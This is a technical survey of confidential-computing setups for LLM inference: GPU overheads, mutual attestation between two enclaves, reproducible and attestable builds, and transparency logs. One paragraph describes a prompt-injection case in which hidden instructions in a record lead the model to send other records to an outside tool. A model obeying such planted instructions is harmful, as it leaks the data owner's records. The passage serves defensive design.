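A model that spans several servers slows down much more. Ordinary clusters use RDMA to move data straight from one machine's GPU to another's, but confidential mode blocks the direct path to the GPU, so data passes through both machines' CPUs instead. *Confidential LLM Inference* gives a limit of 3 GB per second on confidential cloud machines, against 40 GB per second on ordinary ones. The company behind enclave A would do better with a model that fits in a single server. The speed of the connection between A and B matters far less, since it carries only text.

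### What the protection costs

Published slowdowns in confidential mode range from almost nothing to about 40 percent. GPU calculations still run at nearly full speed, so the slowdown comes from communication and depends heavily on how the serving software uses the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, compared runs on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Each command that the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the mode on:

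added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

A step produces one token for every request in the batch. With Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of 8, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 milliseconds in confidential mode. The serving software sent about 185 commands in each step, which roughly accounts for the extra 2.28 milliseconds. Software can instead record a sequence of commands once and have the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, recording them all cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

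Confidential mode also slows serving when the processor copies out each new token. Serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU calculates the next step. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle. The small model Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput this way on an unmodified version of SGLang, a common serving program. Moving the copy to a separate thread nearly eliminated the loss in tests with a larger model.

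Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured inference performance on an H100 on Google Cloud. They found moderate slowdowns but did not profile the system, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown better software could remove. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent relative to the confidential run. Relative to the ordinary run, which the table below uses as the baseline, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The larger of their two models also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

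*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested servers that swap models in and out of GPU memory. Throughput was 31 to 41 percent lower in confidential mode than in ordinary mode. Swapping is a bad case for confidential mode because all the weights have to pass through the encrypted staging buffer each time a model is loaded, while a model that stays in GPU memory only has to be loaded once.

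| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, AMD host | Llama2 7B, various batch sizes | About 4–8%, less with large batches |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | H100 | Models swapped in and out | 31–41% |
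| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |

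The figures for the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4 percent. Reading the prompt generates a burst of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Enclave B might well send long records and need only a one-line reply, so the company should plan for the higher figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the H200, where the slowdown shrank as batches and prompts grew.

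A small model may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared a confidential H100 with rented Intel processors running Llama2 7B under TDX, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. The GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small batches, and the costs were equal at a batch size of 128. The processor also encrypts its memory, and a remote party has only one report to check. In the same study, TDX slowed document search by 6 to 7 percent, which is a reasonable estimate of the slowdown in enclave B when it looks up records.

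### Two deployments with published designs

Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on Private Processing, a system whose design it published in April 2025. The servers are confidential VMs with GPUs in confidential mode. A phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It then connects through another company's relay, so Meta does not see the phone's network address. The phone opens a TLS connection that carries attestation evidence, and checks the enclave's measurement against a third-party log. When a request needs several confidential VMs, they connect to one another over the same kind of attested connection, as enclaves A and B do. Researchers have since reported a relay weakness in the design.

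In September 2024, Microsoft described a different arrangement for Azure, starting with its hosted speech-recognition model. The user's software encrypts a request with a public key from a key service that itself runs in a TEE. The service releases the private key only to confidential VMs whose evidence meets its policy. The user's software has to check only the key service rather than each VM, which saves work when many machines share the load, but every user depends on the key service and its policy.

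Both designs hide the user's network address from the servers that run the model. This makes leaked lengths and timings less useful, since the operator cannot easily tell whose request it is observing. Enclaves A and B would gain little from hiding addresses, because each host knows which organisation rents its machine.

### One confidential VM or several

The company and the organisation could avoid linking two enclaves by putting both workloads in one. Thijsman and colleagues built a prototype, 2cVM, to do this. Before any uploads, a participant sends the agreed manifest to an agent program inside the VM, and the agent refuses any later change to it. The agent signs the manifest with the private key that matches the public key in its SEV-SNP evidence. Each party checks the evidence and the signature, then uploads its code or data. The agent rejects any component that requests access the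 manifest does not grant. When everything has arrived, it runs the combined program and gives each party only the outputs the manifest allows.

Thijsman and colleagues contrast this with Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a Microsoft service for joint computation. The service stores its rules outside the enclave, and administrators or a vote of the members can change them. They also believe that components inside a clean room can see one another's data, but they designed a rival system and are not neutral.

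The slowdown from 2cVM depends on the workload. Matrix multiplication ran about 6 percent slower than in an ordinary VM, and a small image classifier about 14 percent slower. An in-memory database handled inserts and lookups at about half its normal speed, mainly because the WebAssembly sandbox is slow when a program accesses scattered memory locations. None of the tests used a GPU. A large model would need GPU access from inside the sandbox, which the prototype does not demonstrate, and the sandbox would then have to protect the company's weights in GPU memory from the organisation's code. The prototype also leaves out encrypted connections and does not verify who submits each component.

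*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) protects AI agents, programs in which a language model plans tasks and calls other software to carry them out. It runs the agent's code, the language model and third-party applications in separate confidential VMs on one device, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. Each VM starts from a public image and proves to its owner what it is running. The owner then sends the secret part, such as the model weights or the agent's instructions. The VMs attest to one another before they communicate through shared memory that the host cannot read.

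No Arm processor with this feature was on sale, so the researchers used an open-source imitation on a small development board. With models of up to 773 MB, agent queries took at most 5.14 percent longer than with ordinary processes, and at most 2.52 percent longer than with ordinary VMs. These figures probably understate the communication overhead, because the board took between 98 and 485 seconds to answer a query, and any delay in passing messages would be a small share of that time. On a fast GPU, the same delay would be a larger share.

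| | One confidential VM (2cVM) | Several on one device (AgenTEE) | Separate machines (enclaves A and B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps the parties apart | A software sandbox | The processor and its firmware | Separate hardware |
| How they exchange data | Function calls that the manifest permits | Protected shared memory | An encrypted network connection |
| Who chooses the host | Both parties together | The device's owner | Each party for itself |

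The choice between a shared VM and two machines depends mainly on how much the company and the organisation would each lose if the protection failed. In a shared VM, the organisation uploads every record that the program might need, and one break exposes them all, together with the weights. With two machines, a break into enclave A exposes the weights and the records that B has sent so far, but B still protects the rest of its database. However, each enclave then has to verify the other and keep its reference values current. A shared VM is easier to justify when the data is small, the code is simple and both parties accept the same host.

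None of these arrangements controls what an agent does with data it is allowed to read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that external tools and services usually remain outside the protected boundary. Abdollahi and colleagues note that a language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. If one of the organisation's records contained hidden instructions, the model in enclave A might follow them and send other records to an outside tool. The isolation would hold and every report would still verify, so the organisation also needs to restrict which tools enclave A can call.

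## How can two enclaves each know the other's expected measurement?

If the company and the organisation run separate enclaves, each enclave needs a reference value for the other. The safest place for it is inside the enclave's own image, beside AMD's root certificate, because the host cannot change anything there without changing the enclave's measurement. This works well when only one side checks the other. The organisation builds enclave B, computes B's measurement and sends it to the company, whose developers write it into enclave A's code.

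In mutual attestation, B's code must also contain A's measurement, and then neither party can finish its build. If C stands for everything else in an image, the two measurements have to satisfy:

m_A = H(C_A ‖ m_B)

m_B = H(C_B ‖ m_A)

Putting B's measurement into A changes A's measurement. Updating B to match changes B's measurement, so the value in A is wrong again. Combining the equations gives m_A = H(C_A ‖ H(C_B ‖ m_A)), so m_A must be a value that comes out unchanged after both hashes. Nobody knows a faster way to find one than trying candidates, and a measurement on SEV-SNP has 2^384 possible values. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) compares the situation to a deadlock. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) calls it the reference-value bootstrapping problem.

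The developers could instead leave the peer's hash out of the image and have the enclave load it after launch. That removes the circular dependency, but the hash then comes through the host. Zheng and Arden (2020) point out in *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* that the enclave needs a way to authenticate the hash, since the host could otherwise supply that of a malicious program. The published solutions either authenticate a value from outside or have the enclave compute it from data in its own image.

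### Approved signers and notaries

A signature is the simplest way to authenticate a reference value. Suppose both parties trust an auditor and put the auditor's public key in their images. The auditor inspects the two programs and signs their measurements, and each host passes the signed values to its enclave. The key does not depend on either measurement, so both parties can finish their builds. According to Chen and Zhang, Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform built on SGX, works this way.

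SEV-SNP supports a version of this through the ID block. Enclave A's image can contain the digest of the organisation's ID key, and B's image the digest of the company's. Each enclave then accepts any image that the other party has signed. But the company wanted A to answer only the client program it had reviewed, and with this method the organisation could sign a modified client without asking. Chen and Zhang also object that trusting a developer's key means trusting the developer's old enclaves, so an attacker can run one with a known hole and still pass the check.

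A notary keeps the approval of measurements separate from the developers. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes one for Nitro Enclaves. The notary is an enclave with a database of approved measurements. It adds a measurement only when K out of N authorised signers approve, and other enclaves fetch the current values from it when they start. Their images contain the notary's measurement or, if the notary's code changes often, the identity of the key that signs it. Amazon's hypervisor isolates Nitro Enclaves and Amazon signs their evidence, so Nitro customers have to trust that hypervisor, while SEV-SNP customers do not.

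A notary makes updates easy, because the signers approve the new measurement and nobody has to rebuild the other enclaves. But any K signers acting together can approve any program, and an enclave that cannot reach the notary at startup has no reference values. The company and the organisation could limit the first risk by naming one signer each and requiring both signatures. Neither could then approve a program alone, and they would depend mainly on the notary's code and on keeping their keys safe.

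AWS also describes a shortcut that uses its key management service, which gives both enclaves the same secret key after checking their evidence. Each enclave treats the other's possession of the key as proof that it passed. This is technically simple, but each enclave then relies on the cloud provider's key service to determine whether the other is trustworthy.

### A list that both enclaves carry

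Decent, the system that Zheng and Arden built for SGX, needs no trusted signer apart from the chip's manufacturer. It gives every enclave in an application the same authorisation list, which pairs code hashes with the services they may provide. Enclaves A and B would set up a connection like this:

1. Each host starts its enclave, which fixes the measurement. The enclave then loads the list and refuses any later change to it.
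2. A small helper enclave on the same machine checks the new enclave and signs a certificate containing its code hash, its public key and the whole list.
3. When A and B connect, each verifies the other's certificate and looks up the other's hash in its own list, under the service it expects.
4. Each also compares the two lists and ends the connection unless they are identical.

If A's host adds a malicious program to A's list, the list no longer matches B's and B refuses to connect. The comparison also protects B against an enclave it never connects to. Suppose A passes some of B's questions to a third enclave that runs a search tool. B has verified A's code, but if that code takes the search tool's hash from A's host, the host can supply the hash of a tool that records everything. B could not detect this without seeing A's list.

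Two dishonest hosts could give A and B the same bad list, and the enclaves would accept each other. Identical lists show only that the enclaves agree, so the company must check the list in A's certificate before sending the weights, and the organisation must check the list in B's certificate before sending the records.

Operators have to restart every enclave in the application to change the list. To avoid this in systems that change often, Zheng and Arden let the list name a verifier, an enclave that admits new programs by signing their certificates, for example after collecting approvals from everyone whose data is at stake. They also designed revokers, enclaves that publish the hashes of programs with known flaws. The other enclaves regularly request these hashes and shut down if no answer comes, so a host gains nothing by blocking it. The prototype includes verifiers but no revokers.

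Decent saves time when sessions are short because one certificate can serve for many connections. On a distributed database, Zheng and Arden measured up to 7.5 times the throughput and up to 3.67 times lower latency compared with a version that used traditional attestation. That version relied on Intel's online attestation service, which made every new attestation slow. An enclave can check an AMD report by itself, so Decent would probably save less time on SEV-SNP.

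### The peer's hash in HOST_DATA

SEV-SNP's HOST_DATA field can largely replace Decent's helper enclave, because the chip signs the field's value in every report but leaves it out of the measurement. Imamura describes a 2025 design by Momose and colleagues that uses a similar field on SGX, and notes that the scheme would also work on SEV-SNP and TDX. The first enclave's code contains the second's measurement, and the second's field holds the first's measurement.

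For enclaves A and B, the parties would prepare as follows:

1. The company builds A. Its code contains no hash of B and instead takes the identity of its peer from its own HOST_DATA field.
2. The organisation builds B with A's measurement in its code.
3. A's host launches A with a hash of B's measurement in HOST_DATA. The field is too short for the measurement itself.

Each value now depends only on the ones before it:

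m_A = H(C_A)

m_B = H(C_B ‖ m_A)

HOST_DATA of A = SHA-256(m_B)

When the enclaves connect, they exchange nonces, public keys and reports, and make all the checks on signatures, versions and policies that one-way attestation requires. Two comparisons are new:

1. Enclave B confirms that the measurement in A's report is m_A. It then gets its own measurement from a report about itself, hashes it and compares the result with HOST_DATA in A's report.
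2. Enclave A reads HOST_DATA from a report about itself. It hashes the measurement in B's report and compares the two.

Suppose A's host wants A to connect to a malicious program M instead of B, so it launches A with the hash of M's measurement in HOST_DATA. A's own measurement is still m_A, and A would accept M. But the chip copies HOST_DATA into every report about A, so B finds a hash that doesn't match its own measurement and ends the connection before sending any records. The host cannot correct HOST_DATA later, because the firmware accepts it only at launch. The host can start a second copy of A with the right value, but that copy will accept only B.

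M can still connect to the wrongly launched copy of A, but that copy holds no secrets until the company sends it the weights. If the company checks only the measurement before sending them, M can query the model. Checking HOST_DATA as well prevents this, because the company can see that the copy was launched wrongly and withhold the weights.

B's host has even fewer ways to interfere, because B's reference value for A is in the measured image. Changing it would change m_B, and A would reject B. Either host can still prevent the connection by launching its enclave incorrectly, but it could do that anyway by switching the enclave off.

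When the organisation releases a new version of B, the company restarts A with B's new hash, without rebuilding A. A new version of A takes more work, because the organisation must rebuild B and the company must start the new A with the new B's hash. It therefore makes sense to hardcode the measurement of the enclave that changes less often in the other enclave.

HOST_DATA can also hold the hash of a list of measurements, and the host passes the list itself to the enclave after launch. If A and B both start with the hash of the same list, neither image has to contain a measurement, and each enclave can require the other's HOST_DATA to equal its own. The list can include two versions of B while the organisation moves from one to the other. This is close to Decent's design, except that the chip signs the hash directly. HOST_DATA has room for only one hash, so a system that already stores a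 policy hash there, as Contrast does, would have to include the peer's hash in the policy. The corresponding field on TDX is longer and can hold a whole measurement.

### Finishing the other enclave's hash

Chen and Zhang's MAGE avoids the circular dependency by using the way a hash function such as SHA-256 works, reading its input from front to back and keeping a short running state. Anyone who has the state after the first part of an input, and the rest of the input, can finish the calculation without seeing the first part.

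In MAGE, every enclave ends with the same extra section, S, which contains the running state of each enclave just before that section. For A and B:

s_A = state after C_A, s_B = state after C_B

S = s_A ‖ s_B

m_A = finish(s_A, S), m_B = finish(s_B, S)

The states s_A and s_B do not depend on S, so the developers can compute them first, exchange them and then add S to both images. When A needs B's measurement, it takes s_B from its own copy of S and continues the hash over S, exactly as the processor did when it loaded B. Both s_B and S are already in A's measured image, so A takes neither from the host. Chen and Zhang note that publishing the states reveals nothing to a party that already has the code.

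The SGX prototype took about 21.7 microseconds on a laptop to derive one measurement. It added 62 KB to each enclave, mostly hashing code that many programs already contain. One 4 KB page of S has room for 85 enclaves. For 10,000 enclaves, S would need 472 KB, and deriving a measurement would take longer because the hash has to cover all of S.

The method depends on how the chip computes measurements. Chen and Zhang changed Intel's signing tool and the program that loads enclaves so that S is measured last, though they also outline a variant that keeps the standard loader. They suggest that MAGE could work on AMD's processors but did not build a version for them. SEV-SNP's launch digest looks suitable because the firmware also builds it page by page. The launch software would have to add S as the last page, or the enclaves would also need a record of whatever follows it.

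Changing any enclave changes S, so the developers have to rebuild the whole group. Chen and Zhang consider this correct, since a new version should be inspected again. That inspection has to happen outside the enclaves, because MAGE lets A compute the hash that B should have, but the hash does not show what B's program does. Imamura also sees an advantage in this, since a developer with secret code can join the group by contributing only the code's running state.

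### One image for both enclaves

Running the same image in both enclaves avoids the circular dependency between their measurements. Each enclave reads its own measurement from a report about itself and checks that its peer's measurement is the same. The host tells the program at startup whether to act as the model server or the records client, and the program includes that role in its evidence. Both parties must have read the source to know that the program keeps to that role.

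Beekman and colleagues proposed this in 2016 for SGX. Zheng and Arden objected that it scales badly, because every enclave has to contain the code for every role and SGX then had only about 90 MB of usable protected memory. Confidential VMs have plenty of memory, so size matters less for them. But the company and the organisation would have to share one codebase, and a change to either role would require rebuilding and restarting both enclaves.

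A confidential VM's measurement also depends on the hardware platform and, on SEV-SNP, on the number of virtual processors. If A runs the model with 64 virtual processors and B runs its database with four, their measurements differ even though the image is the same. The method therefore works much better for a group of identical machines than for A and B.

### Rebuilding the peer from its source

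Imamura's solution puts the other enclave's source code in the image instead of its hash. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to avoid the same circularity, in which A's source would contain B's, which would contain A's. For any program that expects its own source code as an input, there is an equivalent program that produces that code itself. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own source. A later version of the theorem covers several programs that refer to one another.

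Imamura wrote two tools that apply the theorem, one for Python and one for Nix, a language for describing how to build software. A developer writes each program as a template and uses the other program's name wherever its source should appear. The tool collects the templates and some fixed helper code into one block of data, d, and writes out:

source of A = name "A" ‖ d ‖ helper code ‖ template of A

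source of B = name "B" ‖ d ‖ helper code ‖ template of B

The block d contains the templates and the helper code but no copy of itself. To reconstruct B's source, A writes the name "B", copies its own d, and then takes the helper code and B's template from d. Wherever a template mentions the other program, the tool inserts an instruction to reconstruct it, so the text stays finite. In Imamura's example, two templates totaling 0.9 KB became two programs of 3.4 KB each.

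If the platform measures a script directly, A only has to hash the reconstructed source. Most enclaves run compiled images, so A must first build B's image from the source and get exactly the same bytes as the organisation did. This requires a reproducible build, one that always produces identical output from the same source.

Imamura tested the method on two AWS Nitro Enclaves, each with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, and ran each enclave ten times. Rebuilding the other enclave's image and deriving its measurements took 6.85 seconds on average in one enclave and 6.84 in the other. A comparison version that only reconstructed the source and hashed it took about 0.07 seconds, which shows how much time the rebuild adds. Hashing the source would not be enough for real attestation on this platform, which measures the built image. Each enclave only rebuilt the other's image and displayed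 the result, and the test did not include an exchange of evidence.

A realistic program would take longer to build. Enclave A's image includes an operating system, GPU drivers and serving software, and B would need all the build tools and inputs, and enough memory to use them. Imamura suggests doing the build earlier, inside a separate enclave that signs a statement linking the source to the resulting measurement. Anybody could deliver that statement, since B would check it against the source it had reconstructed. B would then have to trust the maker of the builder's hardware, which may be a different company from the maker of A's.

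Because each enclave has the other's source, A can confirm that B will check A in return, which it could not do from a hash. An auditor who has the source of one enclave can also reconstruct all the others. But every party sees every program, so the method suits open-source systems, and a company that considers its serving code secret could not use it. Another drawback is that, with the current tools, a change to one program changes them all. Imamura proves that only the programs that refer to the changed one, directly or through others, have to change, but A and B refer to each other, so a change to either still changes both.

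### More than two enclaves

Once enclaves have each other's reference values, they still have to verify one another. If each of N enclaves verifies every other, the group needs N² − N attestations, or 39,800 for 200 enclaves. *Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by letting enclaves rely on one another's checks. If A has verified B, and B has verified C, then A can accept C based on B's check, because A knows what code B runs and that this code reports its checks accurately. In the best case, about 2N attestations are enough, or 400 for 200 enclaves.

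Each enclave keeps a list of the peers it accepts, with a policy for each that records what the check covered and when it expires. When two enclaves meet:

1. They open an encrypted connection. Each sends its identifier, the types of evidence it understands and a compact summary of its list.
2. If an enclave does not have the other on its list, it asks for evidence and checks it.
3. Each then sends the entries that seem to be missing from the other's list.

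The summary is a Bloom filter, which can wrongly report an entry as present but never as absent. An error therefore delays an entry without adding a false one. The method also helps when enclaves run on different hardware, because an enclave that can check both AMD's and Intel's evidence can vouch for an Intel machine to an enclave that can check only AMD's.

Kocaoğullar and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulation with 20 to 200 enclaves. In each of 500 rounds, 100 randomly chosen pairs met. Acceptance spread through most networks, but in sparse ones it levelled off slightly below 90 percent. When the researchers made three quarters of all attestations fail, acceptance still spread, but more slowly. Direct checking alone left most lists incomplete. With 200 enclaves, the protocol used about 21.5 KiB of messages and 0.158 seconds of simulator time per round. The simulator time does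 not indicate how fast the protocol would run on real chips.

When enclaves rely on each other's checks, a single break does more damage. The basic protocol assumes that no attacker can get past the hardware's protection, but attacks such as BreakFAST and Staleus have shown that hosts sometimes can. A host that controls one enclave's memory could add any machine to its list, and the other enclaves would accept the entry. Kocaoğullar and colleagues propose an extension in which each enclave signs the policy that describes it, so that a compromised enclave cannot invent entries for others. The signing keys come from a central key generator that every participant must trust and contact regularly, which defeats part of the design's purpose.

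For data centres, Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025) divide the work differently. One infrastructure agent checks the machines, and the services on them verify one another using identities shared by every copy of a service. The researchers designed these identities to cover services that depend on each other.

### Choosing a method

For enclaves A and B on SEV-SNP, HOST_DATA looks like the best choice. It needs no new trusted party, existing chips support it, and neither side has to share its source for the other to compute a hash. If both programs changed every week, a notary that requires a signature from each party would save a lot of rebuilding. MAGE and Imamura's method don't involve the host, but nobody has published a version of either for SEV-SNP.

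| Method | Source of the expected value | Trust added | Work to update one enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signer or auditor | Signed value that the host delivers | The signer, including for old versions it signed | Sign the new measurement |
| Notary service | Notary's database, at startup | K of N signers and the notary's code | Approve the new measurement |
| Decent | List that the enclave loads after launch | The helper enclave's code | Restart every enclave, or use a verifier |
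| HOST_DATA | Hash that the host sets at launch | None, if the owners of secrets check the field | New B: restart A. New A: rebuild B and restart both |
| MAGE | Hash that the enclave finishes from a shared section | None, but it needs modified build tools | Rebuild the whole group |
| One common image | The enclave's own report | None, but both parties must accept all the code | Rebuild and restart both |
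| Rebuilding from source | Peer's source inside the image | The build tools inside the enclave | Rebuild every program that refers to the changed one |

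## What does a matching measurement say about the code, and for how long?

From a matching measurement, enclave B can learn which image A started from, but not whether the code is harmless. To find that out, someone the organisation trusts must read the source, and the organisation needs proof that this source produced the image. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that a customer who gets only the hash of a private program has to trust the developer about everything else.

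Even an honest company can ship an image that doesn't match its source. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and added their own code to its updates. The source repository stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the added code.

### Rebuilding the image

If A's build is reproducible, the organisation can rebuild the image, compute its measurement and compare it with the one in A's report. It then no longer has to trust the company's build server, but it still has to trust its own compiler and other tools. An organisation without the time or skill can rely on independent people who have done the rebuild. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* describes an idea from Debian, a Linux distribution, for several developers to upload signatures confirming that they got the same result.

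Muto and Suzaki (2026) point out in *Attestable Build Chain* that matching outputs do not show what ran during the build. If two rebuilders use compilers with the same backdoor, they will produce the same bad image.

Repeating an ordinary build rarely gives identical output, because builds record the time, the build directory or the order in which the disk listed the files. One dependency with this problem is enough to make the whole build's output vary. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Unreproducible packages fell from 6.1 percent of its 2017 release to 2.0 percent of its 2023 release.

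### How often a rebuild works

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested how often outsiders can rebuild real TEE software. They collected candidates from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. After removing inactive projects, software that did not run in a TEE and products not on direct sale, they had 115 deployments. For each, they looked for source code and a reference to compare a build with, either a published measurement or a release binary. Where they found both, they compiled the latest release from the public instructions and compared the measurements. If that failed, they asked the developers for help.

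Only 27 of the 115 projects had published both the source and a reference measurement. The researchers compiled 25 of these and matched the measurement for seven. With help from developers, they matched three more, for a total of ten, or 8.7 percent of the sample.

The study reports that 91 percent of the projects were not reproducible, but most of these were never tested. For 59 projects, the source was public but there was no reference, so the researchers could not tell whether the builds were deterministic. Of the 27 projects they could test, 37 percent passed. The sample also includes 31 academic projects, many of them probably prototypes, and none of those was reproducible. For a customer, though, a missing reference is as bad as a failed rebuild, because in both cases nothing connects the measurement to the source.

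Nine of the 20 development teams the researchers contacted explained what had gone wrong, and most of the causes were mundane. To reproduce CCF, a Microsoft framework, the researchers needed the directory path on Microsoft's build server. The instructions for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs in SGX, named Ubuntu, but the developers had built the release on Debian. SGX versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB create a new certificate during each build, and the measurement covers the certificate, so it changes each time. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, includes an undisclosed secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Its newer SEV-SNP version is reproducible.

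The researchers never learned why the hashes for eleven projects did not match. A mismatched hash does not show which byte differs. For one of these projects, Mystikos, they recovered the original build path from the published binary and rebuilt with it, but the result still did not match.

Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used build tools such as Nix, which fix every input by its hash, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. Teams that choose such tools may already care more about reproducibility, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The type of TEE had no statistically significant effect, although SEV-SNP projects had the highest rate, with four of 14 reproducible.

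Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers. One treated reproducibility as a priority and would not release software without it. Eight gave it little or no priority. The effort need not be large, since one team had assigned a single employee to it for five or six weeks. But the developer who made it a priority said that customers lose interest when they learn what checking involves, and are happy with a checkbox. Another predicted that confidential VMs would be too large to reproduce. The four SEV-SNP successes are evidence against that, though an image like A's, with GPU drivers and serving software, would probably be harder than most.

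### Builds that sign their output

An attestable build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement about what went in and what came out. In the design by Hugenroth and colleagues, an open-source machine image starts in the TEE, downloads the source code and records its hash. It then runs the build in a sandbox and hashes the result. The chip's signature covers the machine image and these hashes. In Imamura's version, the builder puts them in the report like this:

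REPORT_DATA = H(hash of source ‖ hash of build settings ‖ measurement of output)

Building software runs the project's own scripts, which could be malicious. The image therefore records the source hash before any script starts, and the sandbox isolates the scripts from the program that will report on them.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves and added 42 seconds of start-up time. It made builds about 14 percent longer, or up to 68 percent longer with stricter sandboxes. It compiled Clang, a large compiler, without changes to the source or build scripts.

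The organisation can check the resulting certificate almost instantly, and the company can keep its source private. But the organisation has to trust the builder image and the maker of the build machine's chip. It also has to know the builder's correct measurement, which is the original problem again. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a paper from the vendor Confidential.ai, solves this by making the builder reproducible. The organisation rebuilds that one image and can then check any number of programs made with it.

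Attacks that forge measurements, such as Fabricked and BreakFAST, threaten build machines too. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to act during the build, which leaves little time. This is true of attacks on a running machine, but someone who has stolen a chip's signing key could issue certificates for builds that never took place. One defence is to run a reproducible build in TEEs from several vendors and accept the image only if all the results agree. The organisation is then safe as long as one of the TEEs remains secure, and it need not know which. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores using a cryptographic proof that a specific compiler turned the source into the binary.

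If the source is private, a build certificate shows where the image came from but not whether the code is harmless. Imamura proposes a second enclave that runs automated checks, such as security scanners or AI code review, on the same source and signs a certificate of the results. Both certificates contain the source hash, so the organisation can connect the results to the running image without seeing the code. The prototype ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python, inside SGX.

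Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the good ones, so the organisation should decide in advance which checks it requires. These checks might also miss the deliberate wrongdoing that worries the organisation most. If A's server code copies every record into a log, a scanner for common bugs may not distinguish this from ordinary logging.

### Public logs

Some designs let an enclave accept any image that the other party has signed, as with SEV-SNP's ID block. The company could then sign a special version of A for one customer and show everyone else the clean one. A transparency log makes this detectable. It is a public list that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root, like the one that dm-verity builds for a disk. Proving that an entry is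 in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes.

*Papaya* (2021), a system for training a shared model on data from many users' devices, describes a log of enclave programs. The developer logs each program before releasing it. A device fetches the log's latest root, checks the proof that the program is in the log and stops if the proof fails. Auditors fetch the root in the same way, read the entries and rebuild the programs from source. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) also logs the policies that control access to users' data, so an outsider who watches the log can list every program and policy that a device could ever accept.

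A dishonest operator could show B one version of the log and the auditors another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes two defences. Readers or independent witnesses can compare the versions they see, or the log can run inside a TEE that keeps the operator from tampering with it. The paper adds that the surrounding system must still ensure that every relevant event reaches the log. A log also reveals a problem only after the fact, so B would accept the special version today and an auditor might discover it next week, after the records have gone.

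| Method | What the organisation does | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducible build | Rebuilds the image, or relies on people who have | Its own build tools, or the rebuilders |
| Attestable build | Checks a signed certificate | The chip maker, the build machine's security and the builder image |
| Transparency log | Checks that the image is in the log | The operator or its witnesses, and that somebody reads the entries |

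### Complete and fresh

Even if the organisation has read A's source and rebuilt its image, the measurement describes A only at launch, however recent the signature on it. After launch, a confidential VM may, for example, load kernel modules, start services and bring new libraries into running programs (*PS-UIE*, 2026). Configuration and model weights usually arrive after launch too. If the model works as an agent, its tools and its context (the text it works from) can change with every task.

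In *SinClave*, Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) argue that a measurement must be complete, covering everything that determines how the software behaves, and fresh, reflecting its current behaviour. They demonstrated an attack on SCONE and SGX-LKL, two frameworks for running ordinary programs in SGX enclaves. The frameworks' measurements covered the framework itself, or an interpreter such as Python, but not the program and configuration that it loaded next.

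Owners of such enclaves assumed that an enclave with the right measurement had not yet taken instructions from anyone else. In the attack, the host started the genuine enclave with its own configuration, and the enclave then produced reports containing a public key the host had chosen. The signature was valid, the measurement was right and the key matched, so the owner sent the secrets to the host. A nonce did not help, because the signature was new. The attack did not require a side channel or a flaw in the chip.

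The repair gives every launch a different measurement. The owner's verification service issues a one-time token, and the software that starts the enclave adds a measured page containing the token and the service's identity. The service can work out the new measurement by finishing the hash, much as in MAGE. It accepts each token only once, and the enclave takes its configuration only from the service named on the page. The repair added about 26 milliseconds to each start, and three real applications ran 1.03 to 13.2 percent slower.

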